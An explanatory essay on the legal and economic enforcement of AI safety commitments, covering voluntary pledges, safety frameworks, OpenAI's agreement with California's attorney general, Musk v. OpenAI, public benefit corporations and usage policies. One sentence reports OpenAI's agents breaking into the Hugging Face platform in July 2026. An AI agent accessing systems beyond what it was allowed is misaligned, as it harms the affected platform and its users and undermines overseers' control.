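# Who Can Enforce AI Safety Commitments, and Who Has Reason To

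## Safety commitments and what an enforcer needs

A safety commitment is an AI company's stated promise about how it will develop, test, release or monitor its models. For example, a company may promise to bring in outside testers before a release or to report serious incidents. Companies also have their customers promise not to use a model for fraud or weapons work. Many of these promises have no legal force. Even when one does, there is often an enforcement gap: the party entitled to enforce the promise gains little by doing so, while the people whom a breach would endanger have no right to sue.

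In the skipped-test example, an invented case, a company promises in a document on its website that an outside laboratory will test each new model for dangerous abilities before release. A competitor is about to launch. The test would take two months, and the company estimates the delay would cost it $50 million, so it skips the test, releases the model and tells nobody. The model has not hurt anyone yet. Whether anyone can do something about this depends first on who received the promise.

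### Who receives the promise

Most of the well-known commitments are made to the public at large. They include the pledges that leading developers made at the White House in 2023 and around the Seoul AI summit in 2024, as well as companies' safety frameworks, which are published documents setting out which risks a company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Reading these commitments does not by itself give anyone a contract with the company. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, gives these voluntary commitments a failing grade for accountability because companies report on themselves without outside verification, no institution can impose consequences, and companies rewrite the commitments on their own.

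Vague wording also makes commitments hard to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk-management standards. Most developers hedged their critical commitments with conditional phrases and left the final decision to executives, and some weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why. If the company in the skipped-test example promised outside testing only "where practicable", it may not have broken its promise. The paper acknowledges that loose wording may suit a document meant to guide internal experiments, and that a company that promises less in public may do more in private. Both points are fair, but an enforcer still needs a written commitment that the company has clearly violated.

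In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, which includes independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026), reported that it had no enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding". Despite the setting, the commitment is closer to a pledge to the public than to a promise to a government, because it gave no agency anything to enforce.

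AI companies' promises to governments vary a good deal in strength. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Commerce Department, evaluate their models before public release. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated similar arrangements that began in 2024, in the form of memoranda of understanding. Such a memorandum usually records what the parties intend without binding them in court. An agency holding one can't easily force a company to hand over a model, though it will notice if the company doesn't. A statutory duty is much stronger, because legislators can attach a penalty and name someone to collect it. California's legislators did so in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, the subject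 of *Trust but Verify* (2026) by Ziosi and colleagues.

A company can also make a promise to itself in its charter. Some AI developers, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters also name a public purpose that the directors must weigh. It is mostly the directors and, within limits, the shareholders who can act on such a promise, and in the skipped-test example they have just saved $50 million.

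In contracts, safety commitments are mostly made to AI companies rather than by them. A downstream commitment is a promise that a customer or user of a model makes to the AI company, usually in a usage policy, contract or licence. The company's legal position is about as strong as an enforcer's ever gets, since it can cut the customer off or sue. The economist William Landes and the legal scholar Richard Posner observed in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1974) that most contracts are upheld in practice by the unspoken threat to withdraw future business from whoever breaks them. But an AI company that carries out this threat against a paying customer loses revenue.

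### Standing, cause of action and remedy

Anyone who wants a court to act on a broken promise needs standing, a cause of action and an available remedy. Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court. A cause of action is a legal rule that lets someone sue over a given kind of wrong. A remedy is what a successful enforcer gets, such as a penalty, damages, a court order or the end of a contract.

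Standing and cause of action are easy to confuse, and judges have confused them. In 1974 Otto Passman, a US congressman, dismissed an assistant named Shirley Davis, writing that the job had to go to a man. Davis sued for back pay under the Fifth Amendment. An appeals court accepted that she had a constitutional right to be free from such discrimination, but held that she had no cause of action, partly because her injury was less direct than the injury in an earlier case. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Davis v. Passman* (1979) and explained that the appeals court had mixed up the two questions. The nature of a plaintiff's injury bears on standing, while whether she has a cause of action depends on whether she belongs to the class of people who may use the courts to enforce the right in question. The remedy is a separate question. Passman had left Congress by the time the case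 reached the Supreme Court, so Davis could no longer get her job back, and money was the only remedy that could help her.

The same opinion cites an earlier case that is closer to the AI problem. Congress had created the Securities Investor Protection Corporation chiefly to protect investors, but the justices held that investors could not sue to make the corporation do its duty. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, could. When Congress creates a statutory duty, it may also choose who enforces it. A law requiring outside tests of AI models could likewise protect everyone but allow only one public official to sue.

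The U.S. Department of Justice's *Standing to Sue* lists three requirements for standing in federal court: the plaintiff must have suffered a distinct and palpable injury, the injury must be fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct, and a ruling must be likely to redress it. State courts set their own rules, and some are looser. Treating standing as separate from the merits is fairly recent. *A Cause of Action Anyone* (2025) recounts that American judges for a long time often drew no sharp line between the two and simply asked whether the plaintiff had a legal claim. Today a private plaintiff in federal court needs both standing and a legal claim.

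A member of the public who is alarmed to learn of the skipped test probably lacks standing, because alarm about a risk that everyone shares is unlikely to count as a distinct injury. If a criminal uses the untested model to empty her bank account, she has an injury, but she must still trace it to the missing test by arguing that the laboratory would have found the problem and that the company would then have fixed it. She also needs a cause of action, a rule that lets her sue over a promise the company never made to her in particular.

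### What an enforcer needs

An enforcer needs legal power, a motive, information, and a remedy worth having. For a private plaintiff, legal power consists of standing and a cause of action.

People tend to overlook that a party able to enforce a rule may lack a motive to do so. An attorney general has a limited staff and many other cases, some with identifiable victims. A large customer that relied on the promised test might have a claim, but it may also want to keep its access to the model. Enforcers can be motivated by money, votes, reputation or conviction.

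Information is probably the hardest requirement to meet in the skipped-test example, since the company told nobody. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) described "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor had requested. They recommended protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators to help get facts out. Published frameworks are little help because, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concedes, a reader of the documents can't tell whether companies do what they have written.

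Companies that promise to publish something expose themselves to more scrutiny than companies that promise to do something in private. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on "loss of control", the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. An outsider can investigate this allegation by looking for the assessments, but has no similar way to find out that a private test never took place.

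Finally, an enforcer needs an adequate remedy. A court could order the company to run the test late. That would be useful if the company still controlled the model, but less useful if it had already released the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. Damages usually compensate for a loss, and so far nobody has lost anything. A regulator could fine the company without showing a loss, but whether the fine is an adequate remedy would depend on its size.

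Someone who lacks any one of these can't enforce the commitment. For example, an employee of the company may know and care about the skipped test but have no right to sue over it, while the attorney general may have that right but never learn that the test was skipped.

### When companies comply and when enforcers act

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (2026) argues that a pledge won't slow companies down until safety failures cost them more than racing ahead pays. Economists have a standard way of making that precise. It goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who proposed in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people break rules for the same sort of reason that they do anything else: they expect to gain more from it than from the alternatives. On this view offenders need not have unusual motives, only different costs and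 benefits. In its simplest form, a company keeps its promise when

p × F > G

where G is what the company gains from the breach, F is the size of the penalty, and p is the chance that someone catches the company and makes it pay.

A similar condition describes the enforcer, who acts when

q × s × F + B > C

Here q is the chance of winning, s is the share of the recovery the enforcer keeps, B is other benefits such as votes or reputation, and C is the cost of acting, including any business the enforcer would lose. The table gives invented values for the skipped-test example, with a private plaintiff as the enforcer.

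| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| G | company's gain from skipping the test | $50 million |
| p | chance that someone catches and penalises the company | 0.1 |
| F | penalty | $1 million |
| q | plaintiff's chance of winning | 0.5 |
| s | share of the penalty the plaintiff keeps | 0.3 |
| B | plaintiff's other benefits | 0 |
| C | plaintiff's cost | $2 million |

The company skips the test because its expected penalty is 0.1 × $1 million, or $100,000, against a gain of $50 million. Better detection alone can't change this, because even a company that was certain to pay would lose only $1 million. With p at 0.1, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million to deter the company.

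For the plaintiff, the suit is worth 0.5 × 0.3 × $1 million, or $150,000, and it costs $2 million, so nobody would bring it for the money. The plaintiff would break even if the penalty were about $13.3 million. With the penalty unchanged, an advocacy group would break even if B, the value it placed on the publicity and the precedent, were $1.85 million.

A penalty between $13.3 million and $500 million is large enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile but too small to make the company keep its promise. At $20 million, for example, the suit is worth $3 million to the plaintiff, so the plaintiff sues. The company saved $50 million by breaking its promise, so it still comes out well ahead and can treat the occasional lawsuit as a business expense. Frequent lawsuits are therefore not good evidence that companies are keeping their promises.

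The conditions also depend on each other, because the chance p reflects whether enforcers decide that acting is worthwhile for them. If no private plaintiff will sue and no public official is interested, p is close to zero, and the figure of 0.1 was too high.

This model is a simplification. Multiplying p by F treats a 10% chance of losing $500 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $50 million, but executives may not. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the likelihood of punishment affects offenders more than its severity. Some companies will also run the test because their staff would otherwise resign, or because they think it is right. The resignations can count as part of F, but conscience is harder to include.

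### Enforcement for profit

If enforcers lack a motive, an obvious answer is to pay them. Becker and another economist, George Stigler, proposed letting private firms investigate violations, bring the cases, and keep the whole fine if they won. Landes and Posner replied that this would produce too much enforcement.

Catching offenders is expensive, so a sensible government catches a few and fines them heavily. This deters about as well as catching many and fining them lightly, and it costs less. But a private firm that earns its income from fines responds to a higher fine by putting more resources into catching offenders, as firms usually do when the price of what they sell rises. In Landes and Posner's model, raising the fine always raises the chance of conviction when private firms do the enforcing, while a public agency can reduce enforcement as the fine goes up.

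In the skipped-test example, at the $500 million penalty that deterrence seemed to require, a suit that costs $2 million is worth $75 million to the person who brings it. Law firms would compete to find skipped tests, so p would rise above 0.1. If it reached 0.4, the expected penalty would be $200 million, four times the gain from the breach. Society would be paying for far more investigation than it needed, and companies might start delaying harmless models as a precaution.

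The law and economics scholar A. Mitchell Polinsky showed in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines* (1979) that private enforcement can also be too weak. Private enforcers have to at least break even, and their income comes from violations. If an offence is so harmful that society wants to deter nearly everyone, successful deterrence leaves few offenders to fine, and higher fines can't make up the lost income because nobody can pay more than their wealth. A firm funded by fines for skipped tests would go out of business if every company ran its tests, and companies could then start skipping them again. A public agency could keep operating because it can run at a loss. Polinsky concluded that when the harm is large enough, enforcement for profit falls short of what a public agency would optimally provide, under fairly broad conditions and even if the private firms are cheaper to run.

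Landes and Posner's worry seems to apply best to minor or technical breaches that carry large penalties. Polinsky's fits the dangers that safety frameworks mostly address, where one failure could do more damage than the company could pay for.

Ordinary lawsuits have a milder version of the same problem. Steven Shavell, also a scholar of law and economics, pointed out that a person deciding whether to sue compares her own expected winnings with her own costs. She ignores the legal costs she imposes on others, which leads to too many suits (Shavell 1997, *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*). She also ignores how her suit affects the behavior of other potential defendants. This social benefit may be larger or smaller than her private gain, so there is no general answer to whether people sue too much or too little (Shavell 1982, *The Social versus the Private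 Incentive to Bring Suit*). In the skipped-test example, the suit is worth $150,000 to the plaintiff, and it might be worth much more to everyone else if it led five other companies to run their tests.

One solution is to set the enforcer's pay separately from the penalty. Polinsky found that where private enforcement is cheaper than public enforcement and the enforcers compete, a government can get the best result by paying them something other than the full fine. This generally doesn't work with a monopoly enforcer. In the skipped-test example, if the penalty were $500 million, a plaintiff would need a share of only 0.8%, instead of 30%, to cover the $2 million cost of the suit. The company would still pay the whole penalty, and the rest would go to the public.

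## Public pledges and company charters

The companies that signed the 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul pledges made their promises to nobody in particular, like the company in the skipped-test example. Researchers have since checked how many of those promises they can show they kept.

### The White House and Seoul pledges

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, a practice called red-teaming, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft.

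*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scores all 16 companies on each. It counts only evidence that the companies themselves published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

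The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of them scored zero. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but the individual scores fit 17%.) They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which Wang and colleagues found surprising because companies that offer such rewards normally want people to know about them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk the commitments listed. The best average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many companies got full marks only because they didn't make models that generate them.

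A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it. Only one commitment, on public reporting, included a promise to publish evidence, and the companies have a decent reason not to disclose how they protect their weights. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. So the 53% measures how much an outsider could confirm, and actual compliance may have been higher or lower.

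The disagreements between the two scorers matter to a would-be enforcer at least as much as the average score. The scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 combinations of company and item (about 76%), and ambiguous wording was a main reason they disagreed on the rest. If two researchers on the same project disagree on about a quarter of the answers, a company's lawyers will be able to dispute many of them in court. The July 2023 text also applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company slightly behind its competitors could have released an untested model without breaking its promise. The September version instead compared new models with the company's own best model.

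In Seoul, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't stay below those thresholds. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that the pledge drew on frameworks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had, so publishing one was easy for them. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight companies hadn't published one by late 2025. These breaches were easy to detect, but the pledge carried no penalty, so F in the earlier model was close to zero.

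### Why contract law rarely helps

A contract normally requires each side to give or promise the other something in exchange. The public gave the company nothing in return for its promise to run the test.

A promise to the public can become a contract. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, an English case from 1893, the maker of a supposed flu remedy had advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who used the product as directed and still caught influenza. Louisa Carlill did both and won her £100. The company had asked readers to do something specific and offered a fixed sum to each person who did it. A company that publishes a safety framework doesn't ask its readers to do anything or offer any of them anything in particular.

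Paying customers have a contract with the AI company, but its terms usually don't include the safety framework, and standard terms often contain a clause that excludes anything outside them from the contract.

If the company had put its promise in a contract with someone else, such as the testing laboratory or a government, an outsider could sometimes enforce it as a third-party beneficiary, meaning someone the contracting parties intended to benefit. Courts apply strict tests for this. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court required that the outsider would in fact benefit from the contract, that benefiting her was a motivating purpose of the parties, and that letting her sue would fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. The plaintiff, an employee who blamed her employer's payroll company for unpaid wages, lost because the employer had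 hired the payroll company for the employer's own convenience.

An older California case, *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), is closer to AI safety. Several companies had taken federal money to train and employ jobless residents of East Los Angeles, and the residents sued when the jobs didn't appear. The residents were the obvious beneficiaries of the contracts, but they lost too. The contracts required the companies to refund money to the government if they failed, and let a government official settle disputes. From these terms, the court inferred that the parties hadn't meant to make the companies liable to the residents as well. If an AI company promised a government that it would test its models, a court would probably treat the general public the same way.

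That leaves promissory estoppel, a doctrine that lets courts enforce some promises without a bargain. The plaintiff must show that she reasonably relied on a clear promise and that it would be unjust not to enforce it. In the skipped-test example, the best candidate would be a business customer, such as a hospital that chose this model over a competitor's because of the promised test and then spent money building software on it. The hospital would need evidence that it chose the model because of the promise, and it would have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on a document that the company could rewrite at any time. If the hospital won, it might recover only the money it had wasted. Most people whom an untested model might hurt have never read a safety framework, so they can't show that they relied on one.

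Public agencies have a way around these problems, because they can treat a false public statement as deception without needing a contract.

### Why attorneys general supervise charities

A company can build a commitment into its own legal structure instead of promising it to outsiders. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in every area, benefits all of humanity.

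A nonprofit has no owners to hold its directors to its purpose, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or vaguely defined to do it themselves. State attorneys general therefore act for them. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", and Delaware's attorney general represents them because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. California's attorney general also supervises the nonprofit because it operates and holds assets in California.

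Beneficiaries usually can't sue for themselves. If they could, anybody who disliked a charity's decisions could take it to court, and the charity would spend its donations on lawyers. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reviewed the history in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in *Holt*, the state's supreme court worried about "harassing litigation" from the public but also saw practical problems in relying on a single official. It extended the right to people with a special interest in the trust, such as its trustees, who are few and are responsible for running the trust.

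Everyone else can write to the attorney general. The advocacy group Public Citizen wrote more than once to urge California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate OpenAI, according to its *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*. An attorney general is free to ignore such letters. Bonta did investigate once OpenAI announced that it wanted to restructure, a process that took about a year and a half, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

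OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business. After Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, intervened, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would still control. Both officials agreed not to object in return for nearly identical sets of commitments.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (27 October 2025) sets out the terms agreed with OpenAI's nonprofit. It is firmer than most such memoranda because the parties agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would hear their disputes and that neither could end the agreement without the other's written consent.

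The most important term requires the directors of the for-profit company to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not the financial interests of shareholders. If the company in the skipped-test example had such a rule, a board that skipped the test to save $50 million would have broken it, even though nobody had been hurt. But it would be hard to prove that the directors were thinking about the money, because they could answer that an early release served the mission, perhaps by keeping a less careful competitor from taking the lead.

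The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an approval right over the for-profit company's safety decisions. It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the for-profit company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the safety information its directors get. On paper, the committee is close to a complete enforcer because it has the power to act, good information, and a remedy that works before anyone gets hurt. Its motive is less certain, since most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to restrain.

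California Attorney General Rob Bonta monitors OpenAI less closely. OpenAI must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet his office every quarter. The nonprofit must give the office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the for-profit company's mission, a cut in the nonprofit's own rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Safety decisions don't require this notice, so the office might never learn that OpenAI had skipped a test.

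The attorney general and the nonprofit are the only parties to the agreement, so the attorney general is the natural enforcer. A member of the public who claimed to be a third-party beneficiary would probably fail for much the same reasons as the residents in *Socoma*. The attorney general could go to court over the agreement or use his general powers over charities. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, argued in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that he could in principle use these powers to intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

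The agreement doesn't set penalties for breaches. If OpenAI missed a report or ignored a safety duty, the attorney general would have to ask a judge for an order, and nobody can say in advance what consequences OpenAI would face. His strongest leverage was the threat to oppose the restructuring, and he gave that up when he signed. He reserved his rights, and his promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information. But undoing the restructuring after investors have put in billions of dollars would be drastic.

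Bonta's motives are mixed as well. The agreement opens with paragraphs about the thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year that OpenAI brings to California, and its first commitment is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters there. In his public statement, Bonta listed this among his achievements, next to safety. An official who has worked to keep an employer in the state has some reason to avoid a fight that might drive it out. But both attorneys general are elected, and voters may well reward one who stands up to an AI company. Jennings told the press that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom".

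Some of the language in these agreements is weaker than it looks. The attorneys general required the new company to publish the OpenAI Charter and follow its principles. The Charter is a statement of principles, not the company's legal charter, and it includes a promise to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain argues that this promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

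### The first year under the agreement

Eleven months later, Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI against 20 of the commitments and rated it compliant on only five. The coalition presumed compliance on eight more because there was no public sign of a breach. For example, nothing is public about whether the quarterly meetings take place. It rated three "potentially noncompliant", including the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions, and left the other four partly or wholly undecided. The coalition's members are lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, so their ratings may be severe. The eight "presumed" ratings are more informative, because they show how little even motivated experts could find out from outside the company.

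The best evidence that the arrangement works comes from the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who testified in a lawsuit in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He added that requests for more data had held up other releases and that he had met no resistance. Most safety commitments have less evidence behind them, but outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed or why, and the public learned of the delays only because of the lawsuit.

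There are also reasons for doubt. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help oversee the company, and the committee's members serve part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, it remained unclear whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

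The coalition also complained that OpenAI had yet to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, which the agreement required by late October 2026. OpenAI has since filled the seat, appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, accepts that this met the requirement but notes that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still serve on both boards.

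Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported in a Ukrainian article that Christiano has also joined the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano wrote at the time that he saw a significant risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce it to an acceptable level. Someone who believes that has a strong motive to use the committee's powers, though Christiano is only one member.

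### *Musk v. OpenAI*

The most serious attempt by a private person to enforce an AI company's founding promises came from a competitor, Elon Musk. He co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. He left its board in 2018, made his last payment in September 2020 and launched his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. In August 2024 he sued in federal court, claiming that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a moneymaking business. OpenAI replied that he was trying to hold back a rival.

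Musk tried to bring California Attorney General Bonta into the case. Bonta asked the court to dismiss him from it, citing the Eleventh Amendment, which limits suits against states in federal court, and arguing that Musk had no valid claim against him (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025). Musk also wanted Bonta to join the suit against OpenAI. Bonta's office declined because it did not see how the action served the public interest (Reuters, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2025), and it refused to reconsider two months later (MLex, *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*, 2025). The office was negotiating with OpenAI at the time, so this wasn't simple neglect. But its refusal meant that a private person could go ahead only if the court recognised their own right to sue.

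For a while it was unclear whether donors could sue to enforce a charity's purpose. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a business law professor, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract a donor can't stop a nonprofit from converting to a for-profit. The Second Restatement of Trusts, an influential 1959 summary of American trust law, also said that a person who sets up a charitable trust (the settlor) could not sue to enforce it, but the 2012 edition reversed this.

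In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk had standing as a settlor, as someone with a special interest in the trust, and under a California statute on nonprofit corporations, according to the order on FindLaw. She rejected the argument that he had lost his standing in federal court by giving through donor-advised funds, intermediaries that legally owned the money once he had paid it in. She relied partly on a 2005 case in which a donor who had endowed a chair of heart surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, was allowed to sue when the university failed to fill it with a qualified person.

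Musk claimed to have given his money on two conditions, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it be open source. The judge left that question for trial, so she did not decide whether a trust existed. He had already dropped a claim for breach of an implied contract when the court made him choose among his theories. His fraud claim required him to show that he had reasonably relied on the founders' assurances. They had given him those assurances personally and in writing, and he had kept donating afterwards. OpenAI could still argue that he never believed them, because he testified that in 2017 he had begun to suspect he was "being swindled". Someone with no ties to a company who had only read its safety framework would have a much weaker case.

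The trial ended on 18 May 2026, when a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury had heard three weeks of evidence and deliberated for two hours, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Its verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises, according to Fortune (2026). Musk said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, and she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to the German broadcaster DW.

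The time limit was three years, so Musk needed to show that he neither knew nor should have known of the wrong before August 2021. OpenAI had sent him a draft term sheet for its for-profit arm in 2018 and announced the new entity in 2019. In 2020 he complained publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". He answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he discovered the full extent only in 2023. Others trying to enforce a company's mission will have the same trouble. They may have no clear breach to point to if they sue early, and may miss the deadline if they wait for one. Suing in time over a secretly skipped test is easier, because under California law the time limit generally doesn't start running until the plaintiff has reason to discover the wrong.

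Musk's motive was private, but his lawsuit had public value. He could afford a long case, and it brought out documents that no outsider would otherwise have seen, including private notes from 2017 in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". An attorney general would need this sort of evidence to prove that directors had weighed profits in a safety decision. But Musk was asking for damages for OpenAI's charitable arm and for Sam Altman's removal as OpenAI's chief executive. Neither would necessarily have made OpenAI's models safer, and xAI stood to gain from OpenAI's difficulties either way.

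The ruling on standing helps very few people. It applies to donors who gave for a specific purpose, and a company that was never a charity has no such donors. It is also a trial court's decision, so it doesn't bind other judges.

### Shareholders of public benefit corporations

Attorneys general can't use their powers over charities to supervise a public benefit corporation that no nonprofit controls. If such a company ignored its mission, "only shareholders would have recourse," according to Not For Private Gain (2025).

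Section 365 of Delaware's corporate statute requires directors to balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. Directors meet this forgiving standard if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. They owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. In the skipped-test example, a board that read a memo on the missing test, discussed it for an hour and voted to release the model would probably meet that standard.

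Under Section 367, shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. For example, AP put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in May 2026, when it was moving toward a stock listing. At that value, 2% is about $17 billion. After a listing, a few employees or a small fund could meet the threshold with $2 million in shares.

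A stock market listing makes it much easier for shareholders to sue but does little to make suing worthwhile. A suit against directors for mismanaging a company is usually a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. If someone with $2 million of shares in an $852 billion company won $50 million for it, her shares would gain about $117. In the skipped-test example, the company is $50 million better off, so there may be no damages to win, and the most useful remedy would be an order to run the test. Investors whom the company had misled about its testing might sue for fraud, but that claim would be for their own losses.

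More fundamentally, shareholders get all the profit from an early release, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Some investors might still want the test run, because a catastrophe could wipe out the company's value, and a pension fund that owns a slice of the whole economy would also suffer from damage to other companies. But they would have to learn that the company had skipped the test, and then care enough about a small risk to pay for a lawsuit they would probably lose.

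OpenAI's shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, so they could remove directors who seemed too devoted to the mission. Even the nonprofit has a financial stake in growth. It received about 26% of the new company, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could lead the safety committee to favor releasing models quickly.

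### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a Delaware public benefit corporation, tried to deal with this problem by giving some control to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described the arrangement in 2023, the trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust owns a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, a number that was to grow over time to a majority of the board. It is also entitled to advance notice of certain major corporate changes.

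The trustees' main remedy is to replace directors. If Anthropic skipped a promised test, the trustees could remove the directors responsible and choose others who would insist on testing. They wouldn't need standing, a cause of action, or proof that anyone had suffered a loss. But they would need to find out that the test had been skipped, and replacing a board is a slow way to stop a release that is weeks away.

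It is less clear who can act if the trustees do nothing. Anthropic set up the body as a purpose trust, which serves a purpose instead of named beneficiaries, so no beneficiary can complain to a court that the trustees have failed. According to Anthropic's lawyers, the trust agreement lets the company enforce it, along with groups of shareholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. A state attorney general might have a role if a court regarded the purpose as charitable, but that is uncertain. Large enough majorities of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, though the 2023 description gave no percentages. The trustees' duty is therefore best enforced by the company and the investors they are meant to restrain.

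## Usage policies and model licences

Most of an AI company's legal rights against its customers come from its usage policy, which lists things customers agree not to do with a model, such as writing malware or running scams.

### The chain of contracts

A model often reaches its users through several companies. The developer licenses the model to a cloud host such as Amazon or Microsoft, which runs it on its computers. A software company rents access from the host and builds an application for the public, such as a customer service chatbot. Each step has its own contract. The host agrees terms with the developer, the software company accepts the host's terms and the developer's usage policy, and the end user clicks to accept the software company's terms of service.

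A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a scammer uses the chatbot to write messages that trick pensioners out of their savings. The usage policy is a promise to the developer, so normally only the developer can enforce it, though the host and the builder can enforce their own terms against the next party down the chain. The pensioners have no contract with anyone in the chain, so to sue on the usage policy they would have to qualify as third-party beneficiaries under the strict tests that the residents in *Socoma* failed.

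The developer may not know about the scam either. Amazon, for example, doesn't let model developers see the prompts that customers send through its Bedrock service.

### Why developers hesitate

Suppose the builder pays the developer $5 million a year and knowingly tolerates scammers, who take $20 million from their victims. The developer loses perhaps $100,000 in staff time. Contract damages normally compensate only the party that sues, so the developer could recover about $100,000. That is less than a serious lawsuit costs, and the developer would also lose a customer that pays $5 million a year. The victims' losses give the developer a reason to sue only if it cares about the victims or fears for its reputation.

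A lawsuit would also require the developer to hand over documents. The builder's lawyers would ask how long the developer had known about the scams, why its filters had missed them, and how it had tested the model. The answers might help the victims sue the developer. The company in the skipped-test example has an especially good reason to stay out of court, because a customer accused of misusing the model would ask to see the safety tests.

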